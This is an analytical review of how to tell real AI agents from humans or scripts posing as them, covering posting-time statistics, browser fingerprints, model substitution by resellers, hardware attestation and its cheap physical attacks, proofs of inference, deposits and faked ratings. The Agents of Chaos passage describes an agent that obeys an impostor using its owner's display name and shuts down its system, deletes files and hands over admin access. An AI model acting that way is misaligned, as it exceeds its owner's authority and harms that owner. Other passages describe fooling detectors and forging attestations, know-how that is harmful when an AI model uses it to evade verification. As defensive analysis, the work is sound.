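Li argues that the heartbeat's rhythm is hard to fake because a person would have to keep up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts, but this applies only to someone posting by hand. A person can write six posts in an evening and have a short script publish one every four hours, which gives a coefficient of variation near zero. Li acknowledges that a sophisticated operator could schedule prompts this way, and expects the content to expose some of these operators.

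The coefficient also describes an account's whole history, while a claim about control concerns a particular message. Suppose an agent has published 41 posts at exact four-hour intervals, and its owner dictates another that appears halfway between two of them. The coefficient rises from 0 to 0.11, and the account still counts as very regular. If that post goes viral, the account's timing will wrongly suggest that an AI thought of it.

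### Testing the method against other evidence

Nobody has a list of Moltbook posts that humans are known to have dictated, so Li checked whether the timing agreed with two other signs of human influence, content (such as promotional language) and the profile of the owner's X account. Neither was significantly associated with timing, and the strength of each association was 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

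Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human influence. The results fit equally well with the simpler explanation that timing doesn't measure human influence. One group of 118 identical posts called for AI agents to trade upvotes, and all came from accounts with very irregular timing. Li's method counts these posts as human-influenced, but they more likely came from a script.

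That left the outage as the main test. When Moltbook came back, it had canceled every agent's login token, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Li reports that 87.7% of the authors who posted in the first six hours were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall, and concludes that the human-run accounts returned first.

This comparison has three problems. The 36.9% doesn't match the 54.8% that Li gives for the whole sample. An account that posted both before and soon after the outage has a very long gap in its record, which makes it look irregular whoever was running it. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so a quick return shows that the owner was paying attention, but the agent may have run unaided from then on.

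Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the restart. In one, agents on a timer came back late because their owners had to notice the outage. In the other, these agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and came back first, which Li uses to explain why the autonomous share reached 47.9% over the following days.

### Where the viral topics came from

Li took six topics that had made news, found the first author in the data to mention each one, and compared how common each topic was before and after the outage.

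| Topic | Timing of its first author | Fall in its share of posts after the outage |
|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Promotion of cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility toward humans | ambiguous | 7.2-fold |
| "My human", a phrase for an agent's owner | not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | not classified | 1.6-fold |

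Li attributes the first four topics to humans and stresses that none of the six topics began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first authors were classified by timing, and only 15.3% of all classified authors counted as autonomous. If four authors were picked at random, none would be autonomous about 51% of the time (0.847⁴), and at least three would be irregular about 39% of the time. The table is therefore roughly what chance would produce.

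The declines are also hard to interpret. The phrase "my human" fell further than three of the four topics that Li attributes to people, yet Li traces it to Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". The mix of posts also shifted from casual chat towards advertising after the outage, which would have reduced the share of several topics at once.

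Humans probably started some of these topics, as investigations of individual posts suggest. The timing data add little to that evidence. The site's instructions also complicate the question of control, because an agent could be following the site's suggestions rather than its owner's. Agents did not invent the custom of saying "my human", although the site's standing suggestion does not make the claim of human control false.

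### Scripts and silence

Li found stronger evidence by comparing accounts with one another. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those collected, nearly all on February 5. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be unlikely to comment so close together on 877 posts, so a single operator was probably running all four. Their comments were, however, more varied than those of ordinary accounts. The timing indicates common control and automation, but not whether a language model wrote the comments.

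The four accounts then almost disappeared, and others with different timing took over, including one that usually left three seconds between comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of the 53,809 agents with at least five posts or comments had also stopped posting and commenting by March 9. A change to Moltbook's instructions at the start of March halved the number of posts per day. By then, the site had added its lobster math test and limits on how often agents could post, and Meta had shown interest in it.

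### Telling agents from scripts as they shop

A website can record much more of a visitor's behaviour than a forum that only receives finished posts. In the other half of *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a test shopping site. Twelve people made 72 of the visits, scripts made 432 and agents made 216. Each visitor had to put particular goods in a cart, such as a USB drive with at least 32 gigabytes of storage for no more than $22.

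The median gap between page requests was 3.2 seconds for agents, 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 seconds for scripts. Agents were slower presumably because they had to run their models before each step. People moved the pointer and scrolled more than agents or scripts did.

Xu and Li used 40 such measurements to train four classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples how to sort new cases. They trained the classifiers on two shopping tasks and tested them on a third, with people who were not in the training data. On average, the classifiers labeled 95.8% of visits correctly, and all four identified every human visit.

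Some of the scripts followed fixed rules but posed as agents by controlling the browser through tools made for agents. Of the 360 script visits, one classifier mistook 47 for agent visits, another mistook 46, and the other two mistook none. All 47 of the first classifier's mistakes came in one task, buying wireless mice. The disguised scripts made 48 visits in that task, so the classifier may have mistaken nearly all of them for agents. A site that picked the wrong classifier would not know until scripts began to exploit its mistakes.

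Xu and Li never asked a person to imitate an agent, so the perfect score on human visits covers only people who were shopping normally. Imitation might not be difficult. Passing a reverse CAPTCHA requires acting faster than a person can, but here a person would only have to slow down. Xu and Li consider request timing unreliable because it is so easy to alter. The person could also avoid the telltale pointer movements by choosing each step and having an agent's browser tool carry it out.

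### Fingerprints of the software

Other traces come from the machine and the browser. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up test websites and visited them with six agents, with older automation tools and by hand. They recorded 1,383 visits at three levels: the network address; the opening message of the encrypted connection, in which a program lists the encryption methods it supports; and the details a browser discloses, such as its version, screen size and number of processor cores.

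They then trained classifiers to name the tool behind each visit:

| Evidence | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection only | 45% |
| Network address only | 60% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser only | 93% |
| All three | 99% |

Agents that run in the cloud were the easiest to identify, because each company runs its agents on nearly identical machines. ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the study had, and reported 13 processor cores. Updating all these machines together could also expose them, since ordinary people's browsers don't all update at the same time. Agents on a user's own computer were harder to identify, because they often use the same browser as the user.

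Attempts at disguise often backfired. Crawl4AI, a tool for collecting web pages, replaced the browser version in its user agent string with an older one, but a script on the page could still read the real version. In stealth mode, it reported its notification setting as "default", which no normal browser does. The researchers could detect a disguise from a single mismatch, so a tool that changes one value also has to change every value that depends on it.

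The 99% figure is probably too high for the open web. All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers, and the classifiers were tested on the same tools they were trained on. Fayolle and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other browsers, operating systems or hardware.

A more basic limit is that these disguises were meant to make software look human, and a person who wants to look like an agent has an easier job. OpenClaw and several of the other tools are free to download, and a person who installs one and directs every click has the fingerprint of a real agent, with no mismatches to find. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which identifies agents from their timing, network traffic and actions on the page, notes that the prompts people write affect how an agent behaves. A site might in theory use this effect to detect very detailed instructions, but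 it would first need to know how the same agent behaves on its own.

### Which traces are hard to copy

| Trace | What produces it | How a human can copy it |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced posts | a timer | have a script publish them |
| Pauses between page requests | a model choosing the next step | wait |
| Little pointer movement or scrolling | a tool that clicks directly | use the same tool |
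| An agent's browser details | the software and machine it runs on | run the same software, or rent the same service |
| Thousands of actions a day | automation | hand the work to a script or an agent |

A trace is easy to copy if a mimic can change it without giving anything up. Evenly spaced posts are easy to copy in this sense, and publishing the method makes them easier still, because a mimic who knows Li's cut-off of 0.5 knows exactly how regular to be. One script can also schedule posts for any number of accounts.

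Browser details are harder to fake by hand because they all have to agree, but a person posing as an agent can avoid this difficulty by running the real software. High volume is the only trace in the table that a person cannot produce alone. Someone who uses an agent to produce it cannot dictate most of the words, so the claim that an agent is in control becomes largely true.

A human posing as an agent on a forum can't easily hide a trace that serves the purpose of posing, just as the crawler impostors could not stop requesting password files. That purpose is usually to spread a particular message. The owners of the messaging apps could have changed the timing of their posts or the software that sent them, but not the subject, and the subject led Stewart to them. A person who posts as an AI for fun, or to see who will believe it, leaves no such trace.

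Strict rules based on the traces that are easier to collect would also harm genuine agents. If Moltbook had banned every account with a coefficient above 1.0, it would have removed more than half of its regular authors, including any agent whose owner shuts the laptop at night. To settle the matter, the forum would need to see whether the owner dictated a post, but that exchange takes place in a messaging app or on the owner's computer, where the forum cannot observe it.

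## Proving which model runs and who controls it

An agent's posts and page visits rarely show which language model it uses. Its owner may not know either, because many people reach models through resellers, and some resellers appear to supply a different model from the one they advertise. A signed statement from a hardware chip, or a mathematical proof, gives much better evidence of which model ran. A receiver also needs to know the model's input to show that no human dictated the result.

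### One model sold as another

A program that prompts a model through an API gets back only text, so the provider can answer with a cheaper model and pass it off as the better one the program requested.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell it. It found 17 of these services in use across 187 research papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of them.

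The researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a set of carefully chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At two services, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. In another three cases, the closest match was the advertised model, but the match was unusually poor.

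Four of the 11 mismatches don't look like fraud, because the closest match was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which would probably save the reseller nothing. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its advertised name at all three services, but it answered only about 37% of the questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause from the scores.

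To measure how often tests for model substitution are wrong, researchers set up six services of their own. Three ran the model they claimed to run, and three ran a known substitute. The researchers also tried Model Equality Testing, which checks whether two sets of answers could plausibly have come from the same model.

| Test | Honest services wrongly flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
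| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

If LLMmap's error rate was similar in the real audit, 24 honest endpoints would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average, so false alarms are very unlikely to explain all 11 failures. A failure would be weaker evidence of substitution in a market where few services cheat. If only 5% of services substituted models, about 38% of those LLMmap flagged would be honest.

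A provider can also make detection harder by substituting only some of its responses, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. At a 5% rate, an auditor who sends 100 prompts gets about five substituted answers. A test sensitive enough to notice those five may also flag honest providers, because an honest provider may run the model differently than the auditor would (*API-TAIL*, 2026). Researchers have also trained a weaker model to fool fingerprinting tests.

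An agent built on a shadow API may therefore name the wrong model even if its owner isn't lying. The reseller may not be lying either, since *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) allows that a provider may substitute a model unintentionally.

### Taking over a trusted agent's name

Some models carry out instructions from a fellow agent that they would refuse from a user, so where several agents work together, an impostor can gain more by posing as one of them than by posing as a better model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an experiment in which a person took over an agent by changing their display name on the chat service Discord to match that of the agent's owner. In the channel where the owner normally gave instructions, the agent checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. In a different channel, it accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down its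 system, delete files and reassign administrator access.

The impostor in this experiment was a human using an owner's name. Because the targeted agent relied on the display name alone, a rogue agent could probably impersonate a trusted agent in the same way. *Agents of Chaos* suggests writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel.

Signed messages would prevent this kind of takeover if the receiver checks the signatures. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a rival bot claims to be a trusted trading agent but signs with its own valid key, so a registry lookup returns the rival's identity.

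A key identifies its holder, but any number of programs can hold a copy. *AI Identity* (2026) warns that someone could run hundreds of copies of an agent at once under one identity, for example to inflate a vote. An agent could also present another agent's identity when a task passes along a chain of agents. *AI Identity* argues that preventing this requires hardware that ties a credential to a particular running program.

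### How remote attestation works

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates the program and its data from the rest of the computer and from the people who administer it. The processor can also issue a remote attestation, a signed statement about which program it is running. For an agent, the process has four steps:

1. The developer publishes the agent's source code. Anyone can build the program from it and calculate the program's hash, which changes if the code changes.
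2. When the processor loads the program, it calculates the same kind of hash. This is the measurement.
3. The processor signs the measurement with a private key that the chip's maker has certified. The signed statement can include data that the program supplies, such as an account name or a public key.
4. The receiver checks that the signature traces back to the maker, that the hardware's configuration is up to date, and that the measurement equals the expected hash.

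If every check succeeds and nobody has stolen the signing key, a genuine chip loaded exactly that program. Someone still has to read the source code to find out what the program does, because a program that publishes whatever its owner types also has a valid measurement.

To prove that an AI program controls an account, one must also show that its code takes its posts from a language model and gives people no way to insert or edit them. The program must be the only one able to use the account, because otherwise the account's owner could log in and post by hand. Reading the code can settle the first point, but the second is hard to prove because a human usually creates the account and knows its password.

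### An AI with sole control of an account

*setting your pet rock free*, by the AI company Nous Research, explains that developers who promise to forget the password to an agent's account can't prove that they have. In 2024, team members from Nous Research and from Flashbots, which researches the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, tried to solve this problem with an agent called TEE_HEE. The agent posted on X from inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and its program locked the developers out of the account.

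The developers gave the program the login details for an email account and an X account. The program confirmed that the email account had no recovery options and set a new password that no human saw. It then changed the X account's password, linked the email account to it, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. After that, it requested an attestation containing the X account's name. The published code could not request the attestation without completing the handover, so the attestation was evidence that the program alone held the credentials. The program also created the private key for an Ethereum wallet inside the TEE.

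This established sole control only until seven days after launch, when the program was due to reveal the credentials so that the developers could recover the account. A human could have written any post after that. The developers could also turn the machine off at any time, and X presumably kept power over the account.

The attestation didn't cover the language model, which ran elsewhere. TEE_HEE sent its prompts through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, and the developers acknowledged that they were trusting it to run the model faithfully. In principle, OpenRouter or one of those companies could have substituted another model or a human's words without invalidating the attestation.

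People can also steer an agent through what it reads. Standing instructions from its developers don't make the control claim false. But if the agent reads replies on X, anyone can ask it to publish a sentence word for word, and if it complies, a human has dictated the post without touching the account. Readers can learn from the code which outside text reaches the model, but not how the model will respond.

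Few readers are likely to check an attestation. The announcement of TEE_HEE linked to its code and measurement, but had "TODO" in place of the location of the virtual machine image that readers needed to audit.

An agent can act on its own without being able to prove it, so Nous Research went too far when it concluded that an agent without such an attestation is "just a sophisticated puppet". The attestation matters when someone else has a reason to doubt that the agent is acting on its own.

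Agents with their own accounts and money have since become easier to build. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) trace the practice to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began running an X account and a cryptocurrency wallet in June 2024, and report that the open-source framework ElizaOS made the technology widely available. They describe Truth Terminal as managing its account independently, but Nous Research cited it as an agent whose human operators handled its posts or credentials and could interfere undetected.

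### What it costs to defeat the hardware

An attestation is only as reliable as the chip's signing key. In late 2025, researchers published attacks that extract these keys from a server the attacker can physically reach. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at Ritual, which is building a network that uses TEEs, gives the costs:

| Attack | Published | Intel technology affected | Equipment | Time |
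|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 30, 2025 | SGX, on servers with older memory | under $1,000 | under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | October 28, 2025 | TDX, on servers with newer memory | about $1,000 | about 15 minutes |

TEE_HEE ran on Intel's TDX. TEE.fail reports forging a TDX attestation that passed at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says the attack takes three minutes and defeats the latest protections from all three chipmakers. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run many AI models.

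The chipmakers don't plan to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel reaffirms its position that its products are not meant to withstand this type of physical attack. AMD rules out mitigations on the same grounds in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to the Ritual engineer, software updates cannot fix the weakness, so it lasts as long as the hardware does.

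In the forging condition, K is then about $1,000 plus access to a suitable server. One stolen key can sign any number of false statements until receivers stop trusting it, so a mimic who used it to certify 10,000 fake autonomous agents would spend about 10 cents on each.

The chipmakers' position makes more sense for the usual customer, who rents a server in a guarded data center and wants protection from other software or a prying administrator. With an autonomous agent, the server's owner may have a reason to cheat. Someone who wants to pass off their own posts as an AI's can buy the machine and attack it at home.

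A receiver could insist that the agent run in a large company's data center, where an attacker would have to get past armed guards and biometric locks or recruit an insider. But the attestation has to show where the machine is, and *Physical integrity* finds that Google Cloud's TDX attestation doesn't show this. Its author could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looked the same. Microsoft's and Amazon's systems do tie the attestation to their own clouds, but receivers then have to trust those companies about much of what runs there.

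Intel has published a standard that would let any hosting company sign for the machines it holds, but the tools weren't available when the review appeared. The WireTap researchers recommended that, in the meantime, networks require permission before accepting a machine as trusted. That should make forgery harder, but it brings back the gatekeepers that critics of agent registries dislike.

### Proofs of inference

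Inference means running a trained model to get an output. A cryptographic proof of inference shows which model produced a response without relying on secrets stored in a chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as an answer to model substitution, whether by a routing service trying to save money or by an attacker tampering with the text.

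The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The commitment is a short code that fixes the weights, so the provider can't change them later without detection. With each response, the provider sends a proof that the committed model produced that text from that prompt. The receiver can check the proof without having the weights or running the model.

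To make such a proof, the provider's software writes the model's calculation as equations between whole numbers, using remainders after division by a large prime. Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds. In each round, the verifier picks a random number and the provider's software answers with a simple polynomial. A false total almost certainly leads to a contradiction by the end. A sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds, so checking is fast.

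The prover still has to work through all the terms and account for every intermediate value in the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) identifies this as a main reason proving is so slow, along with arithmetic that AI chips weren't designed to do. The early system zkLLM needed more than 13 minutes for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

Newer systems are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026 and demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what a standard setup needs to process the same prompt, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports 41 to 50 times for a competing system running the smaller Qwen2.5-32B.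 The baselines differ, so these multiples don't show which system is more efficient.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| What one proof covers | by default, one token after up to 1,024 others | a whole reply, including random choices between words |
| Hides the model's weights | yes | no |
| Size of a proof | about 19 MB | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |

FlashProve therefore suits companies that keep their weights secret, while Solberg intends Sable for openly published models and for auditors who can handle large proofs.

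Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that computes with only whole numbers, which doesn't behave exactly like the original. Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. A provider has to serve that version to customers, or its honest responses may fail the check.

Proofs with weaker guarantees can be much faster. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a small sample of them. zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove inference on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The faster method assumes that a verifier can tell different models' values apart, but a determined cheat might find a way around this.

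Song proposes checking random parts of the computation while the provider runs its ordinary model unchanged. Song reports that at the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every response and still be accepted. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take about 6.6 times as many checks. The default settings are enough to catch a provider that uses a cheaper model for a whole response, but not one that mixes two models within each response.

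Even with a large overhead, proofs can be affordable for an agent that posts infrequently. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. An agent posting every 30 minutes, as TEE_HEE did, would therefore spend about $3 a day on proofs, while one that needed a proof for each of a million web requests would spend $64,000. A program inside a TEE could publish only responses that came with a valid proof, so its developers would no longer have to trust a service like OpenRouter.

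A proof of inference covers only the step from prompt to response. If an owner tells a model to repeat a sentence exactly, the proof is still valid even though the claim about who is in control is false. Readers could detect this with Sable, because the prompt is part of what it proves and they need the prompt to check the proof. Song's design hides system prompts and private reasoning, as commercial providers would want, so an owner's dictation could be hidden there too.

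## Deposits, reputation, penalties and limits on actions

An owner who dictates an agent's posts may still pass checks of its name, key, hardware and model. A receiver can also change what a mimic stands to lose or gain without establishing who controls the agent. In the forging condition, K/n + qF > V, F is the penalty for getting caught and V is the value of getting in. A deposit or a lawsuit raises F, and a spending cap lowers V.

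### How a deposit works

Some developers want agents to put down a deposit, which they lose if they misbehave. Much of this work builds on *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for agent registries. The registries run on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain and that can also run small programs called contracts. One registry gives each agent an identity, another collects clients' ratings, and a third records independent checks of an agent's work.

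Ethereum's *ERC-8004* standard takes no deposits itself and leaves "slashing", the seizure of a deposit, to the separate protocols that carry out the checks. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the system on three blockchains from its launch in January 2026 to mid-May and found no working deployment of the registry for checks on any of them.

In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, a developer described how a service called AgentChain uses deposits for computing tasks:

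1. A client submits a task along with the payment, which a contract holds.
2. A worker claims the task, locks up a deposit and returns a result, with a short code that commits the worker to one version of the calculation.
3. For a set period, anyone can dispute the result by putting up a bond.
4. The two sides then split the calculation into parts, find a part they disagree on and split it again. Eleven rounds are enough to isolate one step out of 4 billion.
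5. The contract checks that step. The loser forfeits the deposit or bond, and the winner collects both.

This works because anyone can point to the wrong step in a wrong calculation, whereas a dictated post contains no such step. Suppose an owner stakes $1,000 on a promise never to dictate an agent's posts, then dictates one in a private message. Neither rerunning the model on the same prompt nor a proof of inference would reveal who wrote the prompt. The chance of detection, q, is close to zero, and because the penalty has to exceed V/q, no affordable deposit would be large enough.

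Deposits are better suited to promises that leave evidence when broken, such as a promise to deliver a file or stay under a limit on requests. Even then, somebody may have to judge whether the promise was broken. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) discusses forfeitable bonds for online identities but notes an advantage of a plain entry fee, which doesn't require a central authority to decide who has misbehaved.

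### What honest agents pay

A $1,000 deposit costs an honest agent $50 a year if the money could have earned 5% elsewhere. If the judges also wrongly seize the deposit once in every 10,000 tasks, an agent that does 1,000 tasks a year loses another $100 a year on average.

A fixed deposit also gives less protection as an agent takes on more business. A $1,000 deposit is ample for a single $50 order, but an agent that cheats on 100 such orders at once takes $5,000 and loses only the deposit. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) therefore studies a deposit that grows in proportion to the business an agent handles.

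In Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger deposit can sometimes make cheating more tempting. A cheat loses the deposit once, while an honest agent bears the cost of locked capital in every period. Suppose that cost is 2 cents per dollar each period, and an agent values next period's money at 95% of today's. In today's money, the honest agent pays a total of 40 cents for each dollar deposited (0.02/(1 − 0.95)), and the cheat loses the whole dollar. At 6 cents per dollar, the honest agent pays $1.20, so raising the deposit makes honesty less attractive for an agent with plenty of business. In the model, this never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the agent's fees still cover the cost of the deposit.

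### Building, buying and spending a reputation

A good record works like a deposit that an agent builds up over time. An agent with two years of satisfied customers risks losing their future business if it cheats, and a mimic would need two years of good service to earn the same record honestly.

The ratings that agents collect under ERC-8004 are much cheaper to fake. ERC-8004 bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do so from a new account, and reviewers don't have to show they ever dealt with the agent. Xiong and colleagues found that, for ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent needed only one more perfect score to raise its average to 90. Submitting a rating cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

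Raising an agent's average rating to 90 costs more if the agent already has many ratings, but not much more. An agent with n ratings averaging m needs n × (90 − m)/10 perfect scores to reach 90. An agent with 100 ratings averaging 85 needs 50 perfect scores, which would cost about 14 cents on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains.

Coordinated reviews appear to be common. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, because their accounts' first funds came from a shared source. Unrelated people can also get their first funds from the same place, so this doesn't prove shared control. More than 98% of the ratings also came without proof of payment or a link to a task.

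Xiong and colleagues recommend tying ratings to real transactions and making influence more expensive, for example by requiring a deposit from reviewers. A payment requirement alone might do little, because an owner can pay their own agent from another account and lose only the transaction fees.

A person who wants to pass as a well-regarded agent can also buy a genuine record. Under ERC-8004, an agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. The ratings stay attached to the token, so clients would still see the ones the previous owner earned.

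An agent's owner can also use a good reputation to commit one large fraud. Suppose an agent handles $10,000 of its clients' money each month. It earns 6% ($600) by working honestly and could steal 70% ($7,000), the proportions that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations. If the owner values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's, the monthly fees are worth $12,000 in total ($600/0.05), so honest work is more profitable than theft. At 90%, the fees are worth only $6,000, and the owner gains more by stealing.

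In the second case, a better reputation increases the incentive to steal. If it doubles the agent's business, theft brings in $14,000 and honest work $12,000, so the advantage of theft grows from $1,000 to $2,000. These figures leave out what the owner could earn after starting again under a new name. The quicker and cheaper it is to start again, the more attractive theft becomes.

### The social cost of cheap names

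Friedman and Resnick studied what happens when anyone can take a new name for free. In their model, strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. If only one player defects, the defector earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. If names are permanent, players can punish anyone who misbehaved in the previous round, and nearly everyone cooperates. If new names are free, a player can defect and come back as a newcomer with a clean record.

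Cooperation can still survive if newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes defect against them, but the newcomers keep cooperating until they have a record. Players then gain nothing by changing names, because they would have to start again as newcomers. If a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them, the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no other equilibrium does significantly better.

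These requirements also burden honest newcomers. For example, a marketplace that limits every new agent to small orders for its first month makes fraud less profitable, but it also holds back honest new developers.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but the right fee is hard to set when some players are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and money matters 100 times as much to the poor players as to the wealthy ones. A wealthy player gains 1 by defecting, and only a fee of more than 100 would deter them. A poor player expects to earn only about 10 from the whole game, so any fee that deters the wealthy player will keep the poor one out.

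Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is to give each person one permanent name per community. An intermediary would check who the person is, then sign the new name without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. The person would stay anonymous but couldn't return under a second permanent name. For AI agents, this would make penalties harder to escape, provided people couldn't buy or borrow each other's names. It would not show whether a person or an AI was using the name.

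### How paper wasps police false badges

Penalties also depend on someone making the effort to catch cheats. Queens of the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* have dark facial markings, and those with more broken patterns tend to be better fighters. In 2004 Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale tested what happens when the markings are false. Tibbetts altered the patterns with model-airplane paint, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*. Paint that left the natural pattern unchanged did not make fights worse, so other wasps were reacting to the false markings, not the paint.

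In *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, Tibbetts and Izzo (2010) studied how rivals recognize a cheat. They painted some wasps to look like stronger fighters, gave others a hormone treatment that made them act more dominant, and did both to a third group. They then put each wasp with an untreated stranger for two hours. There were 81 trials, including those for a control group.

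Wasps that only looked stronger received more aggression than any other group, and wasps that only acted stronger had trouble settling who was dominant. Wasps that both looked and acted stronger had neither problem, though their markings were also artificial. Rivals were reacting to a mismatch between appearance and behavior, so a mimic whose behavior matched its markings escaped punishment. A person who posts through real agent software may escape punishment for the same reason.

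Tibbetts and Izzo suggest that a wasp keeps fighting a rival that looks strong but acts weak because it may win a higher rank, so punishing cheats need not be for the common good. A website also benefits from blocking an impostor from its own pages, but it gains little by warning other sites. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread proposed a way to reward such warnings. Anyone who reported an agent would put up a bond, and if someone challenged the report, an outside arbitrator would decide who got both bonds. This would discourage careless accusations, but the arbitrator would still need evidence of what the agent had done.

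### What the law forbids

No general law in the European Union, the United Kingdom or the United States appears to forbid a human to pose as an AI. Disclosure laws mostly address AI posing as human. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty does not apply to a person typing replies under a chatbot's name, because that person is not an AI system. California's bot law, in force since 2019, prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but does not prohibit a person from pretending to be a bot.

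People who pose as AI for money are more likely to break older laws against deception, such as the securities laws that US authorities used against Nate and Presto. Consumer law can also apply when a company misleads customers this way. The US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading claims about a product's main characteristics if they are likely to affect a consumer's decision. A company that charged extra for AI bookkeeping and had people do the work could violate either.

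In some countries, lying to a machine can also be fraud. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a system that responds automatically, if the sender is dishonest and intends to make a gain or cause someone a loss. A person who posed as a trusted agent to get a discount from an automated shop might commit fraud. The Act covers only gains and losses of money or other property, so someone who posed as an AI on Moltbook as a joke would not be committing fraud under it.

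The people running scanners that use ClaudeBot's name to look for passwords have a more serious legal problem, because breaking into a computer without authorization is a crime whatever name the intruder uses.

Enforcing any of these laws requires a defendant who can be identified and brought to court. Nate and Presto were companies with named executives and financial records, but a person who runs a scanner may be anonymous and in another country. Gatta and colleagues similarly argue that people who control agents with no lasting tie to a real person or company may face few consequences after abandoning them. Legal penalties therefore deter companies that sell human work as AI much more than they deter anonymous people who forge an agent's name.

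### Limiting what a visitor can do

Paper wasps accept a rival's markings in brief contests over something of little value, but test them when more is at stake. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) similarly advises public services and businesses to check any evidence an agent brings of who runs it and what its user has allowed. For actions with serious consequences, they should also apply their own safeguards, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the user, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

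Loosemore's main reason is that many agents, such as those working in a user's own browser, will provide no evidence. A limit on the action applies to everyone, so the service doesn't need to know whether a person, a script or an AI is making the request.

Suppose a shop lets any signed-in customer spend $50 a day and asks them to confirm larger orders or a new delivery address on their phone. A thief who gets into an account and gives the name of a trusted agent can still spend only $50 a day, so the thief has no reason to forge the name.

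Pogorelec reports that Cequence recommends limiting the extra checks to payments, changes of payee and changes to who controls an account. Most genuine agents only read pages or compare products, so these checks would slow down few of them.

Users can also set limits in advance. Under ERC-8226, a draft standard that its developers described in the *ERC-8004* thread, a verified person or company gives an agent authority that covers only certain actions, expires after a set time and has a financial cap. The contract for a regulated asset checks this authority before it lets the agent make a transfer.

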